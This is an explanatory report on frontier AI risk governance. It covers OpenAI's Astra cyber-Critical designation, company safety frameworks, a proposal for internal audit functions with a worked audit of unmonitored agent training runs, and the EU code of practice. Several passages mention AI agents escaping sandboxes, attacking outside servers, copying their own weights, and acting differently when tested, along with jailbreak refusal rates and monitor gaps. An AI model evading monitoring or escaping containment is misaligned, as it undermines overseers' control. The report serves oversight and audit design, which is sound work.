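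### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it could open up routes to severe harm that did not previously exist, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

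OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and advises the company's leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release, but it says that the advisory group "may" be involved, which leaves management some discretion.

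OpenAI first used the Critical level in practice with GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, with no human involved. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

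OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100 per cent. The answers may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a private version of the test from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then watched it break out of a well-defended browser and take over the underlying machine. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

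These results are impressive, but they don't obviously satisfy the definition. The announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in detail, while the threshold refers to "many" systems and to flaws of all severity levels, without specifying how many systems are enough. OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of the stricter level, as one would hope, but a company in more of a hurry could have used the same wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

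#### What the designation triggered

Some of the consequences began before the designation was definite. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitored every use of Astra with tools after 7 August. Previously it had required this only for training by reinforcement learning and for evaluations. Work involving Astra also had to meet the strictest security requirements, and much of it was still paused on 18 August, waiting for engineers to move it to more secure systems. OpenAI had already paused some training because of the Hugging Face break-in, and its response to the break-in overlapped with these precautions, so it is hard to say how much the threshold accomplished on its own.

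For Astra's release, OpenAI addressed the risk that people would use the model for attacks and the risk that it would take harmful actions nobody had authorised. It trained Astra to refuse more. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added automatic monitors that can stop an agent in the middle of a task, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

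A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that Astra failed to refuse roughly one such request in 12. Other filters and monitors back up the refusals, so an attacker's chance of success should be lower. But the announcement of 1 September did not include a combined failure rate or specify what rate would have been good enough. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it described and decided that the safeguards sufficed. It disclosed enough about the results for outsiders to question that decision, but not enough for them to reproduce it.

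OpenAI used the Critical level again in November 2026 for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, and released it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 safety framework and wanted the new version to combine its safeguards in training and deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by late November. It has nevertheless introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. An auditor who used the April 2025 text would therefore be checking OpenAI against rules that no longer fully match its practice.

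### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers draw the line in different places. The following table compares the frameworks that three of them published in 2025.

| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | What follows when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, some forms of misalignment | Stronger security and safeguards; a governance body must accept a safety case before general release |
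| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (version 1.1) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | At "high", no release until safeguards lower the risk; at "critical", development stops |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | Release depends on test scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests |

xAI's limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, because they are numbers. They are not necessarily strict. Its criterion for loss of control included a dishonesty rate below one in two on a particular test, so a model that lied in 49 per cent of the cases would have passed. Meta's limits are firmer about stopping but harder to apply. A model is "critical" in Meta's sense if it would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a catastrophic plan, and that depends partly on what other tools are available at the time. Google DeepMind relies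 more on argument, since a safety case can take account of evidence that a fixed score would miss. The quality of the decision then depends on how independent and how well informed the governance body is.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the frameworks more systematically in December 2025. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score and explained it, quoted any relevant passage, and suggested an improvement.

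Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting practices already in use.

The gap between the best available practice (75 per cent) and the median (20 per cent) was widest in governance. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0 per cent. Anthropic received 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft received 25 per cent each for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 per cent on involving internal audit. Frameworks often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" about major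 steps like pausing development.

A score of zero means that the framework did not contain the commitment. The company may still have, for example, an internal audit department that its framework never mentions. A company can also earn points for a promise it doesn't keep. The criteria follow a proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the study, so the researchers were partly marking companies against their own idea of good practice. They published the reasons for every score, which makes this much easier to correct for. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0, so they don't show whether its new reports make up for the lost pledge.

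The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, grades companies' conduct as well as their frameworks in its AI Safety Index. One of the index's six areas is governance and accountability, which includes company structure and protection for whistleblowers. The December 2025 edition gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute campaigns on the subject it grades and has publicly condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Even so, its index and the SaferAI study, which use different methods, both put Anthropic at or near the top and find the industry as a whole weak.

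### Whether criteria from older industries fit AI

The main objection to the SaferAI study is that frontier AI differs too much from nuclear plants and airliners for a fair comparison. Aviation became safe through decades of investigating accidents. Engineers could count how often a valve or an engine failed and combine those rates into an estimate for the whole machine. AI developers have no comparable record for the harms that worry them most. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem engineers don't face with mechanical parts.

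Stelling and colleagues accept most of these differences but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the worst harms could be irreversible and capabilities can jump unexpectedly, companies need to settle their safeguards in advance rather than learn from accidents. Their case for preparation is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a company can credibly estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, probably in part because nobody has solved this problem. No practical number of test runs could support a claim that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. When Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in 2024, it explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

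The objection is much weaker for governance. A company doesn't need a failure rate for language models to appoint a risk executive, state who can veto a launch or let internal auditors report to the board. Banks use the same arrangements for risks they often measure badly. Developers have also invited the comparison. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that the policy's second version drew on risk management in other high-consequence industries. A low score for measuring catastrophic risk is therefore easier to excuse than a zero for independent review.

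### Outside standards and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies could make their frameworks easier to audit by tying the safeguards to an outside standard. The clearest example is a set of five security levels for protecting model weights, proposed in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. At the fourth level, SL4, a company could probably withstand most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Google DeepMind links its thresholds to recommended RAND levels. Anthropic expects its industry recommendations for the thresholds on new biological weapons and automated research to require security "roughly in line with" SL4, but it does not commit to reaching SL4 in its own plans for these thresholds.

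The levels give auditors a shared vocabulary that is more concrete than "strong security". However, they come from a research report, not from a recognised standards body with an accredited scheme for certifying companies. They also address the theft of model weights. Even excellent protection for the weights would leave much of the containment problem unsolved, because an agent could break out of a test and attack another company's servers without copying its own weights.

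The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published technical reports in 2025 on setting thresholds, assessing capabilities, choosing mitigations and using third-party assessors. The reports help companies compare their practices and use terms consistently. They would give a new developer a good account of how to design an evaluation, but they would be less useful to an auditor because they describe practices without setting a score or a level of evidence that a company must reach.

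On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common standards tied to capability thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that companies currently make expensive safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable rules. The main measure it suggests, to be used alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Before passing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models effectively.

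Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and the result is harder to dispute than whether a model can attack "many" systems. But perplexity is a rough guide to danger, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking ability if only one was trained extensively on security tasks. It also depends on the text being predicted, so developers would first have to agree on the text, keep it out of their training data and decide who runs the test.

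## The proposal for an internal audit function in AI companies

A board that has approved a safety framework still needs to find out whether the company follows it, but the executives who could tell the board usually want to release the next model. Jonas Schuett, a lawyer who now goes by Jonas Freund, argues that frontier developers should address this problem by setting up an internal audit function. According to GovAI's *Jonas Freund*, he leads that organisation's risk management team and regularly advises AI companies.

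*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* uses "internal audit" only for the third line of the three lines model, the independent team that reports to the board. The term can be confusing because many people use it for any check that a company makes on itself. The team's head, the chief audit executive, tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on how large the risks are. When Schuett made the proposal, no frontier developer appeared to have such a team. In the later SaferAI study, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

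### What internal audit should catch

A company can overlook a risk because nobody is responsible for it, or because two teams each assume that the other is. If security staff monitor the agents that customers use, and researchers monitor the agents in evaluations, a new cluster of training machines could easily go unmonitored. Schuett expects internal auditors to find some of these gaps because they look at the whole company. He cites the many entries in the AI Incident Database as a sign that failures are fairly common, but acknowledges that no public data show how many came from gaps in coverage.

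Other controls seem adequate but don't work, perhaps because the company relied on a single measure or didn't expect anyone to try to get around it. Schuett considers such failures one of the best arguments for the three lines model. His later paper applies it to model evaluations. Developers may never test for a particular capability, laboratory results may not predict how a model behaves in the real world, and the people running the tests are often the people who built the model. Internal auditors could use early evaluation results to predict later ones. If the predictions were inaccurate, the board would know to put less weight on the tests.

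Safety frameworks have a similar problem. A pause is extremely expensive, so the staff who judge whether safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are. Auditors could sit in on the meetings where staff make this judgment, interview the participants and read the documents to see whether anyone seriously considered stopping.

Finally, boards may be told too little. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI, whose directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Altman returned four days later. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, adds that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence for auditing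 safety controls, though it shows how badly a board can fare without its own source of information.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. He argues that delay can also benefit the developer, citing Alphabet's loss of $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because an audit of controls on severe risks would probably not have caught a chatbot's factual errors. A developer should expect some delay from internal audit, and should want it anyway because of the harm it might prevent.

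### How it differs from other checks

AI companies already have staff who evaluate models and staff who attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Kumari describes this work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An internal auditor would check whether the red team had tried the attacks that matter, whether management had fixed the weaknesses the team found, and whether a bad result had ever delayed a release. Auditors can also commission a red team themselves, but they report their findings to the board.

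A whistleblowing channel works only if somebody notices a problem and dares to report it, whereas internal auditors examine the areas on their plan whether or not anyone has complained. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive complaints, because they are more independent than other departments and reporting to them would not make dangerous details public. He notes that internal audit doesn't typically have this role.

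External auditors are the closest substitute for an internal audit function. Schuett argued in 2022 against relying on them alone because they may lack context, the company may withhold sensitive information, and they usually see the company at only one point in time. Embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, reduce all three problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which Schuett co-wrote under his new name, recommends that developers host such assessments continuously and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

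In the first exercise of this kind, in March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. External testing like this makes internal audit less necessary for finding flaws in monitoring, but someone still has to check whether the company repairs them after the evaluators leave, and examine everything the evaluators had no time for.

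### How a company could set it up

Schuett left open how a company would organise internal audit in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address this question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They draw on professional auditing standards and practice in other industries, not on a trial at an AI company.

They distinguish three levels of audit, and the level affects how often an audit is worth repeating.

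| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast the findings age | Suitable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters on harmful answers | Quickly | More than once a year where the risk is highest |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Yearly for stable controls, continuously where software can do the checking |
| Governance | Who may approve, escalate or stop | Slowly | Yearly |

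Model-level audits give the most direct information about danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Governance audits are cheap and cause little disruption, but they can mislead. For example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited known flaws it had left unpatched. Gomez and colleagues find that combining all three levels gives the most durable assurance, at the highest total cost.

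Gomez and colleagues adopt the IIA's reporting line, in which the chief audit executive answers to the board. They add that the auditors' rewards shouldn't depend on developing or releasing models.

A company can staff its internal audit function with its own employees, outsource it, or combine the two. Employees know the company and already work within its security arrangements, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm can start quickly and bring experience from other industries, but may know little about how the company trains models. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

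Access determines how much the auditors can conclude. They can judge a control's design from documents, but to test its operation they also need interviews, incident records and often technical evidence such as logs. They can give "reasonable assurance" if they have enough evidence; otherwise they can give only "limited assurance" and should explain what was missing. Gomez and colleagues recommend easy access to policies and much tighter conditions for technical material. They cite the precedent of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that inspected hidden reasoning by two OpenAI models for a fixed period and at a capped rate.

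Professional standards call for a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, but Gomez and colleagues think a frontier developer needs at least an annual audit plan with periodic updates, for example every quarter. They cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so three would come out between annual audits. They suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems.

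In the proposal's sample report, each finding has a risk rating, a description of its possible impact, a recommendation, an owner, and a response from management with a due date. This format is conventional, but it makes neglected fixes easy to spot.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company's management tells the board that it monitors every training run in which a model can use tools. In such a run, a model might have a command line and web access, and receive a reward for completing programming tasks. The board approves an audit covering July to September.

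#### The criterion

The claim is too vague to test, so the auditors begin with the company's written rule. It requires the monitoring software to receive a complete record of the model's actions in every run where the model can execute code or send network traffic. The software must flag certain behaviour, such as an attempt to reach an address not on the approved list. An engineer must review each serious flag within 30 minutes and may halt the run.

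The rule covers the three things Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine in agent monitoring: whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. If the rule had covered only the first, the auditors would have reported a design weakness before looking at any runs.

#### The evidence and the sample

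The auditors request the monitoring policy, the templates that researchers use to start runs, the engineers' duty roster, the record of flags and responses, and the monitoring logs. They also request the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns runs to machines, because the monitoring team's own list would leave out any run that the team didn't know about.

The scheduler recorded 1,200 runs with tools. The auditors match them all against the monitoring logs and find no log for 14. A random sample of 60 runs would have had about a 49 per cent chance of missing all 14, so it would have been a poor way to test a claim about "every" run.

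Sampling is more useful for checking the quality of the monitoring, because that check takes human judgement. The auditors pick 60 of the 1,186 monitored runs, 40 at random and 20 because they were unusually long or gave the model unusually wide permissions. The records are complete and contain 45 serious flags. Engineers reviewed 39 of these within 30 minutes but took longer to review the other six, which all came in overnight. At the auditors' request, a red team also stages 30 harmless imitations of forbidden behaviour, and the monitor catches 27.

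#### The finding, its rating and the repair

The auditors then interview the researchers responsible for the 14 runs. Eleven runs came from a team whose new template lacked the monitoring code. In the other three, an engineer had turned off the monitor because it slowed the run, and had forgotten to turn it back on. The main finding might read as follows.

| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
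| Rating | High |
| Finding | 14 of 1,200 runs with tools had no monitoring |
| Possible impact | A model could attack an outside system without triggering an alert |
| Recommendation | The scheduler should refuse to start a run with tools unless the monitor is receiving data, and should stop the run if the data cease |
| Management's response | Agrees; will correct the template within 7 days and install the automatic block within 30 |
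| Owner | Head of training infrastructure |

The auditors rate the finding high, even though the company monitored 98.8 per cent of the runs, because of what an unmonitored model could have done and because no other control would have raised the alarm. If a gateway had blocked all outside traffic from the 14 runs, a medium rating might have been fair. The auditors report the late reviews and the three missed imitations as separate findings because the automatic block would fix neither.

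After 30 days, the auditors try to start a run without monitoring and compare the two sets of records again. They close the finding only if the scheduler blocks the run and every new run has a log. If management misses the deadline, the chief audit executive tells the board.

#### The report to the board

The board needs a report of perhaps two pages. It should begin by stating that management's claim was false, then give the findings, the deadlines and the limits of the work. One limit is that nobody has a full record of what the models did in the 14 runs. The network logs show no connection to an unapproved address, but they would not show everything a model tried on the company's own machines. The directors must then decide whether the team with the faulty template can continue training for the 30 days until the block is in place.

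Whether directors can enforce such a decision depends on the company. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, so it could presumably demand the automatic block. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, but Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for decisions such as risky releases to go to the board. An auditor at Anthropic might therefore not know who had to act on a report, even though they would know where to send it.

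### Objections and replies

#### Few auditors understand the technology

Schuett accepts that few people know both internal audit and frontier AI. He suggests that developers hire experienced auditors and teach them about AI, and train AI governance experts in auditing. The shortage matters less for system-level audits. In the monitoring example, the auditors mainly compared records, checked response times and interviewed staff, and brought in a red team for the technical attack.

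Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This matters especially when auditors have to judge whether a test brought out everything a model can do. AI tools could help auditors, but they are not yet dependable. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A new audit team would do well to start with monitoring, access controls and incident response, and leave the hardest questions about the models themselves to specialists.

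#### There are no agreed criteria

Schuett also acknowledges that methods for auditing frontier AI do not exist yet and that new ones might quickly become outdated. But an auditor doesn't need an industry standard to discover that 14 runs had no monitoring. A company makes many factual claims that can be checked this way, and its board should know which are true. The lack of a standard matters more when the board asks whether the company's rule is strict enough. The rule allows a serious flag to go unread for 30 minutes, and an agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

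Outside work may supply some of the missing criteria for judging an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which make clear what a reader must assume to trust an audit's conclusions. They would help a board tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Shared criteria would be an improvement even if the companies wrote them, although the companies would have an incentive to choose criteria they already meet.

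#### Employees depend on the company they audit

Internal auditors get their salaries from the company they criticise. Schuett concedes that managers often find informal ways to influence them, and cites research in which auditors sided with management instead of monitoring it. Giving the board control over hiring and firing the chief audit executive helps, but it doesn't protect the staff auditors need to interview.

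A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why that matters. The company fired three employees in October 2026 for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and none of the three is described as an auditor. But one of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an auditor would learn very little from interviewing employees in that position.

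Outside evaluators also depend on the company they assess, because they can lose a valuable client much as employees can lose their jobs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Schuett recommends having both an internal audit team and outside evaluators, since an outside evaluator can expose an internal team that has become too lenient, and an internal team can tell the board when the outsiders have missed something. Illinois now requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which makes this combination more likely.

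#### Audits breed false confidence

Critics of the three lines model complain that when several people are in charge, no one takes real responsibility. An engineer may be less careful with a monitor because an auditor will check it later, and directors may treat a clean report as proof of safety. Schuett's own case for internal audit gives some grounds for this worry. He argues that the first developer to set up the function would probably get most of the publicity benefits, and he notes the concern that appearing to be audited can matter more than the audit's substance.

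Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors state how much assurance they are giving and how gaps in the evidence affect it. The monitoring report does this by disclosing that nobody has a full record of the 14 runs. The disclosure helps only if directors read it, but without it the board in this example would have gone on believing that the company monitored every run. A vague audit can create false confidence, which is a good reason to distrust it but not to prefer management's unchecked claims.

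#### Access creates security risks

An auditor with broad access is another person whom a spy could bribe or a hacker could impersonate. The danger is greatest for model weights and details of unfixed flaws. Most audits don't need the weights, though, and the monitoring audit could be done with logs and interviews. For more sensitive work, Gomez and colleagues recommend a clean room, where specialists can examine material but not copy it, on machines with no outside connection, while the company records everything they do.

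Internal auditors have an advantage here because they already work within the company's security perimeter. Outside evaluators need additional restrictions, such as a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than the developer's own staff, who may be free to change jobs immediately. If a company still refuses access to evidence, the auditors should tell the board and give only limited assurance on the controls that depend on it.

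## European and US state laws that make internal controls a duty

A developer that never sets up an internal audit team, or that drops a promise from its safety framework, may face only criticism. Laws in the European Union and several US states have begun to change this by requiring the largest developers to document how they control severe risks and to report serious failures to a public authority. The European rules also describe in some detail who does what inside the company.

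### The EU's duties for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. As the European Commission explains, the rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 55 of the Act lists four duties, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as follows:

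- evaluate the model to identify and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and reduce those risks more generally;
- track and report serious incidents;
- keep the model secure against both digital and physical attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models released before then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

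The four duties are short and don't specify how an engineer should test a gateway or whom a board should put in charge of it. Independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice for the Commission, which companies may choose to sign. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments over 40 pages. CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

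### What a signatory has to do

#### Write a framework and decide whether to proceed

A company that signs the chapter must adopt a safety framework like those that developers already publish. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also explain what safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

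The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case, for example, its tests missed some of the model's capabilities or somebody gets round the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them.

Anthropic signed the code and later dropped its own pledge to stop, whatever its competitors did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. As a signatory, it is still committed to proceeding only if the risks are acceptable, with no exception for being behind a rival. But each company writes and justifies its own test of what is acceptable, and a company worried about its competitors could write a lenient one.

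Once a model is on the market, the company must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. A near miss can trigger an early review. If the hacking agent from the earlier example found a hole in the gateway but did no damage, the company might have to review its whole framework as well as close the hole.

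#### Report to the AI Office

A company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it internally. It must also give the AI Office a model report by the time a model goes on the market. The report explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company reached its decision to proceed.

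Two requirements for model reports would be especially useful to a sceptical reader. The company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the model did as well as its score. It must also describe the access and resources its evaluators had. If a model fails to break out of a network in an afternoon, that is much weaker evidence that it can't than if it fails over several weeks. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

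A company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. Companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercial secrets from these summaries.

#### Let outsiders test the model

Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. "Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator that also runs a joint business group with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, might have trouble meeting this definition.

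A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The second is when the company searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do the work, but it could reward a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The European Commission has been consulting experts on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators.

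After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

#### Report incidents

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

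| What the model was involved in | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must analyse the root cause, including any safeguard that failed. An agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company's servers would seem to fit the second row, even if the developer had not released the model.

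#### Divide up responsibility

The eighth commitment concerns who is responsible for risk inside the company, and it follows the three lines model closely.

| Responsibility | Who can hold it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as an audit or risk committee, or another independent body | Above the three lines |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
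| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products | Second line |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" | Third line |

A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, counts as having fulfilled the measure. It may divide the work differently, but it must then show that its arrangement is clear and suits the company. In the hacking test, the head of research could be responsible for the risk of an escape but couldn't also be the executive who monitors how well the company manages it.

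This commitment makes internal audit more than an academic suggestion, because a signatory without it has to explain what its equivalent is. Gomez and colleagues wrote their proposal partly to show companies how to carry out the commitment. However, the words "or equivalent" allow something weaker, such as an occasional review by staff who also advise management. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible.

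#### Secure the model

Under the chapter's security commitments, each company sets a security goal, which must at least cover outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The company must also cover insiders, which can include an AI model trying to copy its own weights. The listed measures include 256-bit encryption, a register of every place where the weights are stored, and a check at least every six months on who has access. A company that departs from a listed measure must achieve the same objective in another way and justify the alternative.

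But like RAND's security levels, these criteria mostly protect the model from theft. The chapter calls for sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, to reduce the risk that the model will copy itself out, but doesn't specify how many escape attempts a sandbox must withstand. The company has to address an agent's attacks on other people's servers under its own tiers for cyberattacks and loss of control.

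### Who signed the code and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the full code, including Anthropic. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

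Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is heading in the wrong direction. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. The Act still applies to companies that have not signed, and any of them with a sufficiently advanced model on the EU market has the same four duties as OpenAI.

The number of signatories is a poor indicator of safety because many are small companies without a model in the highest category, so the safety chapter does not currently apply to them. It matters more that the largest American laboratories have signed.

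### From the Act to a harmonised standard

A company can show that it meets its duties under these laws in three ways, each of which gives it a different degree of legal protection.

| Route | What the company relies on | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Commitments it has signed | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and more predictable enforcement |
| Harmonised standard | A European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal | A presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers |
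| Other adequate means | Its own evidence and arguments | No presumption; the Commission assesses the evidence |

The code's advantages are mainly practical. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, so they know what an inspector will look for. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

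A harmonised standard would go further. If it specified a way to test an agent's containment, a company that passed the test would be presumed to have met the part of its legal duty that the standard covered, and a regulator who disagreed would have to show why. Under Article 55, companies can rely on a code until a harmonised standard exists.

Standards for frontier models may take some time. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have concentrated on a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver those standards by April 2025. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU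 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. In September 2026 the Commission was still presenting the code as the tool for developers of general-purpose models.

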